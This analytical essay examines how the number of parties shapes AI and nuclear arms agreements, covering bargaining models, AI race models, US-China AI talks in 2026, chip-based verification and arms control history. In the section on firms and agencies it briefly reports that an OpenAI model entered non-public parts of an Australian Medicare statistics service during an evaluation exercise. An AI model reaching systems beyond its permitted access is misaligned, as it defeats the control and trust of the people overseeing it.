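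In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, players moderate their demands because the others can replace them. That assumption fails if a state that refuses to join can wreck the agreement from outside, a harm the model leaves out. Nobody can replace the United States or China in a cap on frontier AI, so either could hold out under any voting rule. A state with few chips could do so only if the rules gave it a veto.

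Unanimity also has advantages. Miettinen and Vanberg cite James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's argument that a larger required majority makes decisions slower but less likely to harm any given member. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) describes a case in which everyone prefers unanimity. The drafter has to make the proposal more attractive to the voters, but benefits too because moderate proposals are more likely to pass. A founding group that needs every signature may therefore write a better text than one that can proceed without a few.

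A third party can also prevent agreement when nobody has secrets or makes vows. In the standard bargaining model of war, two states that have complete information and can commit to their promises always have a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016) shows that with three states, such a settlement may not exist under the same conditions.

An agreement among three parties can be harder to reach than one between two, partly because two of the three can make a side deal. Suppose that three states would gain 12 in total if they all restrained their AI development, but any two could break away and run a joint project worth 10 to the pair. However the three divide the 12, at least one pair will get 8 or less and will do better by leaving. If there were only two states, and each could get 3 by itself, they could split the 12 equally, and neither would want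 to leave because each would get 6.

### When states compare themselves with rivals

Extra states can also make concern about relative gains less of an obstacle to cooperation. A state with this concern may refuse a deal that benefits it if its rival would benefit as much or more. Realists, who see international politics mainly as a struggle for power and security, treat this as a major barrier to agreement. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that it is a serious barrier when there are two states but a much smaller one when there are more.

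Suppose a state's score is its own gain minus the average gain of all the other states. If there are only two states and a deal gives each of them 4, both score 0, so neither has a reason to sign. If there are also three outsiders that gain nothing, each party's four rivals gain an average of 1, so each party scores 3. If each outsider instead gains 2 by catching up while the two parties hold back, that average rises to 2.5 and each party scores 1.5.

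The same scoring changes how easily two states can sustain restraint over time. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each if both restrain, 1 each if both race, and 4 and 0 if only one races), two states that care only about their own gains can sustain restraint if they value next year's results at least a third as much as this year's. If each subtracts its rival's gain in full, mutual restraint and mutual racing both score 0, so the states cannot sustain restraint however much they value future results. Adding three outsiders that gain nothing makes restraint possible again if the two states value next year's results at least 54% as much as this year's. But if restraint lets each outsider gain 2, the two states score 0.75 whether they both restrain or both race, so mutual restraint again gives them no advantage over mutual racing.

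Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less, even between two states, if the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma. In a Stag Hunt, for example, a state that moderately dislikes its rival's gains can still prefer joint restraint to racing alone.

Comparison with rivals also affects whom the parties want to admit. Suppose again that a deal gives 4 to each member and nothing to outsiders. If two of five states are members, each member scores 3. A member's score falls to 2 with three members, 1 with four and 0 with all five. States outside a two-member deal score −2 and would like to join, but the members have a reason to keep them out. The members would want to admit a state that made the deal more valuable by joining, such as a potential spoiler.

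Joseph Grieco, a leading realist critic, objected that Snidal's choice of assumptions let him avoid the realist argument when he should have confronted it. Snidal replied with another proof, meant to show that the effect of the number of parties doesn't depend on the assumptions Grieco disputed. Both arguments appear in Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, along with a reply from Robert Powell, whose model Grieco had called constructive but incomplete.

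Powell disagreed with Grieco about why states care about relative gains. Grieco wrote the concern into each state's preferences, with one term for the state's own gain and another for the gap with its rivals. Powell argued in *Anarchy in international relations theory* (1994) that this may suit a particular model but not all models. In Powell's own work, states worry about a rival's gains when the rival could use them in a later attack. If so, an AI system that could disable another country's defences would make relative gains matter regardless of the number of states.

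The arithmetic above also gives every other state equal weight. If the United States and China each compare themselves only with the other, both score 0 from a deal that gives each of them 4, and adding outsiders doesn't change that.

A further problem arises when outsiders share the benefits. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, argues that Snidal's conclusions fail for public goods when many states are involved. The summary gives no proof, but a simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose an AI cap makes all five states safer by 4, and the two that sign it each lose 1 by complying. Each party then gains 3, while the other four states gain 3.75 on average, so the party scores −0.75. With no outsiders, each party would have scored 0. States that care about relative gains may therefore refuse to sign if they expect outsiders to free ride.

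Vetoes multiply with the number of states whose consent a deal needs, while relative gains matter less as the number of rivals in the world grows, whether or not those rivals sign. The theorem about vetoes and Snidal's argument are therefore compatible, although they seem to point in opposite directions. Milner (1992), in *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, raised the issue of which states to count in Oye's work, where it is unclear whether "the number of actors" means all potential cooperators, those who negotiate or those who finally agree. A deal between two of five rivals needs only two acceptances and still lets each party pull ahead of three other states. This combination of few vetoes and many rivals is the most favourable, as long as the other three can't catch up or build the dangerous system themselves.

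### Races among several developers

If there is no agreement, the number of developers can affect how much risk each one takes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.9, its AI has a 90% chance of working and a 10% chance of causing a disaster.

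A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means capability matters much more than cutting corners.

The table gives the probability of disaster for two and five teams when e is 0.5, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

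| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 6, two teams | μ = 6, five teams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 55.6% | 72.2% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

When no team knows any capabilities, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth e × s more than losing, where s is the safety level, so the expected gain is e × s × ε/μ. The extra danger lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/n, because its lower safety matters only if it wins. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it loses less by cutting safety.

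When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is. A leader with a small lead cuts safety to stay in front, while one with a lead of at least e can be completely safe. Extra teams make a close rival more likely. With μ at 6, the average lead is 2 when there are two teams and 1 when there are five.

When teams know only their own capabilities, extra teams can make the race safer. Weak teams take the most risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. In the example, five teams are more dangerous than two if μ is below about 3.8 and less dangerous if it is higher.

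Enmity can matter as much as the number of teams. With public capabilities and μ at 6, halving enmity (e) from 0.5 to 0.25 reduces the risk with five teams from 18.7% to 9.9%, close to the 8.1% for two teams with e at 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and sharing discoveries, and recommend mergers as the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. If two of the five teams merged and the new team was otherwise like the rest, the risk would fall from 18.7% to 15.3%. Getting down to two teams through a single merger would require four teams to agree, and each could hold out for better terms.

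The teams in this model are developers, not states. A treaty between two countries with five leading companies each could restrain ten teams with two signatures, but ten countries with one company each would need ten signatures.

The percentages are illustrative, because nobody has measured μ or e for real developers. All teams in the model also have the same enmity and choose their level of safety only once. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the model could include unequal enmities, uncertain information about capabilities and a race that unfolds over time. Any of these might change the effect of adding a team.

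In their model, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. Once teams know their own capabilities, learning about their rivals' can raise the risk further. With two teams and μ at 6, it rises from 2.1% when teams know only their own capabilities to 8.1% when they know everyone's. But with μ at 1 it falls from 55.6% to 41.7%, so secrecy about rivals isn't always safer. The model has no inspectors or binding promises about safety, but an AI treaty could have both. Where knowing rivals' capabilities would make the race more dangerous, inspectors could confirm that a developer was complying without revealing how close it was to its rivals.

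## Two parties: the United States and China

The United States and China have reached several understandings about AI since 2024. As of early December 2026, none of them limits how powerful an AI system either country may build.

### What the two governments have agreed

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first formal talks on AI risk but issued no joint statement. That November in Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covered only that use of AI and included no way to check compliance.

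Accounts of Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 differ. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opens with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' summaries and found that they meant different things by "stability". Washington presented the summit as a set of practical deals, and Beijing as a doctrine for the relationship. According to a commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, the meeting moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

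Talks on AI itself followed in September. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their existing trade consultations. Xi then visited Washington, and the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though some experts considered the steps important.

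The two governments use different names for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are otherwise nearly identical. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council wrote "AI Dialogue". Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the talks are about superintelligence in the usual sense.

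A near miss at sea may have led to the incident channel. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a column on a Chinese technology site, retells a CNN report from 18 September that US military analysts had used a chatbot that spring to process intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. US forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. Negotiators met in New York two days after CNN published the story. The timing suggests a link, but neither government has connected the two events.

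US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

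The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives the fullest account of the understanding on military AI, based on what Bessent told CNBC the next day. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further than either, but the phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in the other two accounts. None of the three describes a cap on development or a separate session of the AI dialogue, which was due that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20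 summit in Miami.

### A treaty game for two players

The absence of a cap does not prove that one is impossible. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) works out when two rival powers would keep an AI treaty. The guarantees would come from an extra processor attached to each AI chip. This processor could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used and block forbidden uses.

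In their model, two states have already signed, and each can keep the treaty or secretly break it. Once one discovers that the other has cheated, it abandons the treaty too and both race. The payoffs depend on four quantities:

- Keeping the treaty is worth 1 to each state.
- Winning the race is worth W.
- An unrestrained race ends in catastrophe with probability d. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both states, and so is losing the race.
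- The state that cheats first goes on to win with probability p.

A cheat can therefore expect W × (1 − d) × p, and the treaty is stable if this comes to less than the 1 that each state gets by complying:

**W × (1 − d) × p < 1**

For their main example, Aarne and Petrie set W at 1.5 and d at 10%. Cheating is then worthwhile only if p is above 74%, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.74 is about 1. A state that secretly started a forbidden training run and was caught quickly might have a 60% chance of winning. The expected value of cheating would then be 0.81, compared with 1 for complying, so the state would do better to comply.

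How soon inspectors discover cheating matters because it determines p, the cheater's chance of winning the race. If they discover it at once, the race starts nearly level and p is close to 50%, but p could be much higher if a project stays hidden for a year. A treaty like this can therefore work even if cheating is possible, as long as the cheater's head start is short.

The main example depends heavily on W. Aarne and Petrie estimate that W would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in direct proportion to their size. It would be near 1 for a state that mostly wanted to keep what it has. At W = 2, the limit on p falls from 74% to 56%, although a 33% risk of catastrophe would raise it back to about 75%. At W = 10, even a state with no head start would prefer to race unless it thought the risk of catastrophe was above 80%.

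The 10% figure for d comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the risk of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. Aarne and Petrie raised that estimate to 10% because they wanted to estimate the risk in a world without coordination, and because a race could also cause a war. But each government's decision depends on its own estimate of the risk, so a leader who thought it was 1% would cheat at any p above 67%.

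Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI, though both outcomes are worth 0 in the model. If losing to a rival were worth 0.3, cheating would be somewhat more attractive, and the limit on p in the main example would fall from 74% to about 68%.

The model also leaves out third parties. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company in a third country builds the dangerous system while the two parties hold back, and that this outcome is worth 0 to both of them. Keeping the treaty is then worth 0.9, and the limit on p falls from 74% to 67%. The risk of a third party building the system therefore makes the two parties more likely to cheat each other, even if no third party ever does.

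### When one side is ahead

States deciding whether to join a treaty face a similar choice, except that one may start ahead of the other. The table shows a state's expected value from racing when winning is worth 1.5. An equal treaty is worth 1, so the state should join wherever the value in the table is below 1.

| Chance of winning the race | 10% risk of catastrophe | 20% risk | 30% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
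| 50% | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 60% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 80% | 1.08 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 1.22 | 1.08 | 0.95 |

Aarne and Petrie write that a state with an 80% chance of winning the race may still want to join the treaty, given plausible values. It would not join at the values in their main example, because racing has an expected value of 1.08, which is higher than the treaty's. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%, or if it put the risk at 10% but valued winning at less than about 1.39. The leading state can prefer the treaty because it still has a one-in-five chance of losing the race, which could also end in disaster for everyone.

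The weaker state can also offer the leader concessions to join. With a 20% chance of winning, it can expect only 0.27 from racing, so it would gain 0.73 from an equal treaty and could give up part of that gain. If concessions take from one state exactly what they give to the other, the two shares always add up to 2, and any treaty that gives the leader between 1.08 and 1.73 leaves both better off than racing. At 1.2 for the leader and 0.8 for the other state, the leader gains 0.12 and the other gains 0.53. The concession might be a higher cap on the leader's training runs, or something unrelated to AI, such as better terms of trade.

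A concession large enough to get the leader to sign may be too small to stop it from cheating. Suppose the leader accepts a share of 1.10. If cheating in secret would raise its chance of winning from 80% to 85%, its expected payoff from cheating would be 1.15, and it would break the treaty. With a share of 1.2, it would comply. But every concession to the leader also makes complying worth less to the weaker state. With a share of 0.8, the weaker state would cheat if that gave it more than a 59% chance of winning, compared with 74% under an equal treaty. An unequal treaty therefore needs better inspections of the weaker state.

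Concessions also fail if both states think they are ahead. If each believed it had an 80% chance of winning, each would demand more than 1.08. Their demands would total more than 2.16, but there is only 2 to share. This could happen even if neither state were lying or hostile.

There are signs of such a disagreement. In the interview that AsiaOne reported, Bessent said China was probably many years behind in building its own AI chips. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. In Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited by Huxiu, the best American model scored only 39 points more than the best Chinese one on a public leaderboard, which gives it about a 55% chance of winning a direct comparison. Chip-making ability and leaderboard scores are different measures, so each government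 can find evidence that favours it.

### Distrust and verification

Equipment that both sides can trust may be easier to build when there are only two rival blocs. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make its own security processor. Every output would have to pass through both, and the chip would shut down if the results didn't match. A hidden weakness in one processor would then be useless without a matching weakness in the other. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the chips if they believed the blocs weren't colluding. Each chip would need more processors if there were more groups that distrusted each other.

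Factories would need checking too, and Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of finished devices in detail, perhaps one in a thousand. If a state secretly put 1,000 compromised devices into production, this would catch at least one 63% of the time. The chance falls to about 10% for 100 devices and 0.1% for one. A forbidden training run would need many compromised chips, but a thief might need only one to copy a powerful model out of the system. Sampling is therefore much better for enforcing a cap on training than for preventing theft. Aarne and Petrie would add other checks, including cameras, resident inspectors and searches by intelligence agencies.

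The treaty could use this equipment only to verify compliance, or it could have the chips block forbidden work. With verification alone, each state keeps a large stock of unrestricted chips. It can respond quickly to cheating, which keeps p low, but if the treaty collapses, both states can immediately turn those chips to the most dangerous uses. Chips that enforce the rules prevent most cheating. But a state that got around the restrictions could pull ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted, so p would be higher. Aarne and Petrie think this may make states less willing to sign an agreement that relies on chips to enforce the rules.

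Somebody also has to update the rules on the chips as AI changes. If each set of rules expires and both states must approve the next, either state can make the chips lock down by refusing to sign. A state that had secretly escaped the locks could use this veto to disable its rival's chips. If one signature were enough to extend the old rules, a state could publicly accept stricter rules while secretly keeping some of its data centres on the old ones. A third approver wouldn't necessarily help, because under majority rule two of the three could refuse to extend the rules until the third gave in to their demands.

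The incident channel raises a simpler version of the same problem, because two governments have no neutral third party to decide what counts as an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche's argument, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

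### The firms and agencies behind each signature

In the treaty game, each state is a single player that either complies or cheats. In practice, companies train nearly all the leading models, and several agencies in each government influence AI policy.

Some advocates of an early deal count laboratories instead of states, arguing that only about two dozen laboratories matter and that time for an agreement is running out. Katja Grace, who led the survey of machine learning researchers mentioned above, has argued that few people would need to agree. If so, the United States and China would be a good place to start, since the two governments could reach a large share of those people through their own laws.

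Large groups of laboratories, like large groups of states, are likely to include an unreliable member. If each of 24 laboratories had an independent 98% chance of complying in a given year, the chance that all would comply would be only about 62%. But laboratories are easier to control than states. A government can inspect a company, fine it or take away its chips without abandoning the treaty. This is a strong reason to count ten companies in a two-state deal differently from ten sovereign states, at least where the government wants the companies to comply. If the government secretly wants its companies to race, having more of them makes cheating easier to hide.

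Governments also depend on companies to tell them what has gone wrong. EconoTimes notes that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during a training and evaluation exercise. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government did not learn of this until September. Washington could hardly warn Beijing promptly about a similar incident if the company involved had not yet reported it.

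The agencies running the talks are mostly economic. Huxiu reports that the US Treasury leads the American side and that China has not said publicly which body would run its side of the channel. China's commerce ministry announced the first dialogue, while its foreign ministry speaks for the country's wider AI diplomacy. In Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson said China was willing to continue the dialogue with Washington but also said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. A trade official who agrees to a limit on AI may have no authority over the army's AI projects or the laboratories that would have to comply.

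American agencies have also disagreed in public. Bessent had said that the Treasury and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, differed on chip restrictions, but he played down the differences after Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the large disputes that remained after the meeting.

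The new controls did not break any AI agreement, because the talks had left chips out. Huxiu reports that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, had said export controls were not on the agenda. Leaving chips out probably made it easier to agree on an incident channel. Keeping them out of talks on a development cap would be much harder, because the number of chips each side owns affects its chance of winning a race and therefore the terms it would accept. Export controls could push a Chinese government towards a treaty by lowering its chance of winning, or away from one by convincing it that Washington wanted to keep it behind.

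### A treaty, an exchange of methods, or just talks

The case for a treaty is strongest when the two countries are nearly level and both take the danger seriously. In Aarne and Petrie's main example, racing from a level start is worth about 0.68 to each state, and an equal treaty is worth 1. Under the treaty, each state gives up a valuable chance of victory but avoids defeat and the risk of catastrophe. Concern about relative gains, which is strongest between two rivals, weakens this case. A government that cares mainly about its lead will set W high and have more reason to race.

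Bessent takes the opposite view of leadership, and in the same interview called an American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If he is right that the lead is large, the United States would give up more than China by accepting equal limits, and the table above shows why it might refuse. But a lead reduces the chance that an American system causes the catastrophe only if the United States uses the extra time to be careful.

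Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, favours starting smaller. According to EconoTimes, he suggests that the two countries might first exchange limited technical information that doesn't reveal sensitive details, though distrust between the governments could hinder even that. Methods for testing whether a model is dangerous would be an obvious candidate, and Bessent expected the dialogue to cover them.

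Such exchanges could make a later treaty possible by changing what governments believe. If shared tests persuaded both sides that the risk of catastrophe was 20% rather than 10%, the limit on p would rise from 74% to 83%, and a leader with an 80% chance of winning would prefer an equal treaty to a race. If the tests were reassuring, they would make racing look better. An exchange that revealed how close each side was to a breakthrough could also make the race more dangerous, which Armstrong and colleagues found happens in some cases when rivals learn each other's capabilities.

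Others favor continued talks without a signed agreement. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has made a case for this. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) stresses regular contact before an emergency. Talks need no inspectors or Senate vote, and a government can stop attending if it learns nothing useful. They could help in a case like that of the cargo ship, where one side is about to act on an AI system's mistake and the other knows the facts.

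Talks of this kind work well with two parties because a warning has only one recipient, who can answer it directly. But they barely change the payoffs of the race, so a laboratory that would gain by training a dangerous model before the talks would still gain by training it afterward.

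## Nuclear arms control: from two powers to three

Between 1972 and 2010, Washington and Moscow agreed to a series of binding limits on nuclear weapons, something Washington and Beijing have not done with AI. Britain, France and China also had nuclear weapons throughout this period but were not parties to the agreements. The last limits lapsed in February 2026, when the US government declined to prolong them without China.

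### What two parties agreed

| Agreement | Main limits | Checks | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Two sites each with defences against missiles, later one, and 100 interceptors per site | Satellites and other national means | US withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles: 1,054 US and about 1,600 Soviet on land, up to 710 and 950 on submarines | Satellites and other national means | Expired in 1977 |
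| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspections until 2001 | US withdrew in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, for each side | Up to 18 inspections a year, data exchanges | Expired in February 2026 |

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) took two and a half years and produced the two 1972 agreements. These limited things that satellites could count, such as missile silos, because there were no foreign inspectors. The INF Treaty let inspectors make 20 short-notice visits a year at first and keep a permanent watch outside one missile plant in each country. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States 846. Under New START, inspectors could choose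 a missile and count the warheads on it.

SALT I set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union because the United States had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile, and the agreement capped neither. Many in Congress disliked this, and at Senator Henry Jackson's urging, Congress asked that no future treaty give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union. Two countries can meet that demand by accepting equal limits.

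### The allies left outside

Leaving out Britain and France kept the talks to two parties, but Moscow wanted compensation for their weapons. In 1972 Soviet negotiators counted nine allied missile submarines, built or under construction, alongside 41 American ones. They declared that the Soviet Union could add submarines if the allies added any. The United States rejected this claim, but the two sides signed the agreement anyway.

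The same dispute did more harm in the INF talks, which opened in November 1981. A year later the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to cut Soviet medium-range missiles in Europe to 162, to match the British and French total. The United States refused to bargain over the forces of two independent countries. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, as new American missiles arrived in Europe, and the talks resumed only in 1985. In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev dropped the demand to count British and French missiles, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty the next year. The dispute over the allies' weapons explains only part of the delay, since the two sides also disagreed about the American deployments and missile defence.

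Vladimir Putin revived the claim in February 2023, when Russia suspended its participation in New START and he said that any further talks would have to take British and French weapons into account. Britain has 225 warheads and France has 290, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The two countries declared in July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces. In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in French warheads (SIPRI, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). Both steps give Moscow more reason to want British and French weapons counted.

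### China and the end of the INF Treaty

China was free to build the missiles that the INF Treaty banned the United States and Russia from having. Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of the missiles in China's rocket force would have violated the treaty if China had been a party. Putin had warned in 2007 that Russia would find it hard to stay in the treaty while its neighbours built such missiles. The United States and Russia called on other countries that year to accept the same ban, but none did.

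The United States' formal reason for leaving was a Russian violation. Since 2014 it had accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729, at forbidden ranges. Russia denied it, and NATO backed the accusation in 2018. When Donald Trump announced the withdrawal that October, he complained about both Russian and Chinese missiles. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, later cited only the Russian violations, which he said had created an "intolerable disadvantage" (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*).

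A serious violation can end a two-party treaty even when no third party is involved. But China's missiles gave the United States a reason to want similar weapons even if Russia had resumed complying, which probably made the United States less interested in saving the treaty.

### The push for three-way talks

John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, extended the argument to long-range weapons in 2019. Two-party negotiations "don't make sense when you're in a multipolar nuclear world", Bolton said, according to the Arms Control Association's *China’s Stance on Nuclear Arms Control and New START*. (The association is a Washington group that campaigns for arms control.)

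New START was due to expire in February 2021, and the Trump administration at first insisted that China immediately join talks on its future. China stayed away when American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in June 2020. The US envoy, Marshall Billingslea, tweeted a picture of empty seats with Chinese flags, as the Arms Control Association's *No Progress Toward Extending New START* recounts.

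Two weeks later Fu Cong, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said China would join "the next day" if the United States agreed to reduce its arsenal to China's level, but he predicted that this would not happen (Washington Times, 2020). In an interview that the ministry published, Fu argued that the gap between the arsenals left no "fair and equitable basis" for three-way talks.

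The administration then gave ground. Trump called China a "much lesser nuclear power" in July and said he would settle with Russia before the two countries went "to China together", the Arms Control Association reported. By the end of August, Washington was seeking a framework with Russia that would cover all nuclear warheads and that China could join later, according to the Association's *U.S. Shifts Arms Control Strategy with Russia*. Russia wanted to extend New START for five years without conditions. *U.S., Russia Hit Impasse on New START* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) described a stalemate that October. CSIS's *The Future of U.S.-Russian Arms Control* records that American and Russian experts in a dialogue later complained that the requests about China and a freeze on all warheads had bogged down the talks.

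Joe Biden dropped the conditions after taking office in January 2021, and the two governments extended the treaty within two weeks. This is the closest the nuclear case comes to an experiment on the number of parties. Talks between the same two countries about the same treaty stalled while the United States wanted China included, and succeeded once it dropped that demand. In effect, demanding immediate Chinese participation had given Beijing a veto over an agreement between Washington and Moscow. Dropping the demand may not be the only reason the talks succeeded, though, because Washington had already softened it by August 2020 without getting a deal, and in January it also gave up its demands about warheads and inspections.

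### After New START

New START allowed only one extension. Putin proposed that both sides respect its limits for another year, but Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). The day after the limits expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave the reasons in *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control*. Rubio wrote that earlier deals were "between two powers, not three or more", and that the United States could soon face two nuclear peers. He also pointed out that Russia had stopped implementing New START in 2023. DiNanno added that the treaty had never covered Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons.

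China's ambassador told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that expecting his country to join three-way talks was "not fair, reasonable or realistic", according to Space War. Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 show why the two sides' views differ so much.

| Country | Warheads available for use | Of these, deployed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 |
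| China | 620 | 34 |

SIPRI notes that even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States. But Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for long-range land-based missiles than either country. Beijing can therefore cite its warhead count to argue that it is a minor nuclear power, even though its launcher count lets Washington call it a peer.

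On New START's last day, there were reports that Washington and Moscow had an understanding to act in good faith and discuss updating the treaty over the next six months, according to *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires* (Albertson, 2026). After those six months, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were holding no such talks.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first summit of its kind. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. According to Kommersant, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the next day that there were no grounds to expect formal talks on nuclear arms control, either with the United States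 alone or among all three countries.

China showed slight signs of movement. Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump told Fox News that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether the United States will give up 2,000 weapons. That is Trump's account of a conversation, not a Chinese proposal, but it is a much smaller demand than the 3,080 weapons the United States would have to give up to match China's level.

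### The arithmetic of parity

Two countries that each want to match the other can agree on any equal number. Suppose that there are three, with arsenals a, b and c, and that the first two each insist on matching both rivals combined:

- a ≥ b + c
- b ≥ a + c

Adding the two inequalities gives a + b ≥ a + b + 2c, so c can't be more than zero. The third country must therefore have no weapons, and the other two must have equal numbers.

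Relaxing one demand isn't enough. If Russia wants only to match the United States (b ≥ a), while the United States still wants to match Russia and China combined, then a ≥ b + c ≥ a + c, so China must again have no warheads. If Russia also wants compensation for Britain's and France's 515 warheads, there is no solution, even if China disarms.

The breakup of the Soviet Union turned a two-party nuclear treaty into a five-party one. Washington and Moscow had signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in July 1991, and five months later there were nuclear weapons in four successor states. The treaty took effect in December 1994, after Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had agreed to keep no nuclear weapons. Ukraine received security assurances and other compensation in return. China has a large arsenal of its own and no evident reason to accept such a bargain.

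Weaker demands can be met together. If the United States and Russia each accept a fraction f of their two rivals' combined total, each needs at least c × f/(1 − f) warheads, where c is the number China has.

| Share of rivals' combined total that each insists on | Minimum for the US and Russia if China has 620 | Minimum if China has 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 620 | 1,000 |
| 75% | 1,860 | 3,000 |
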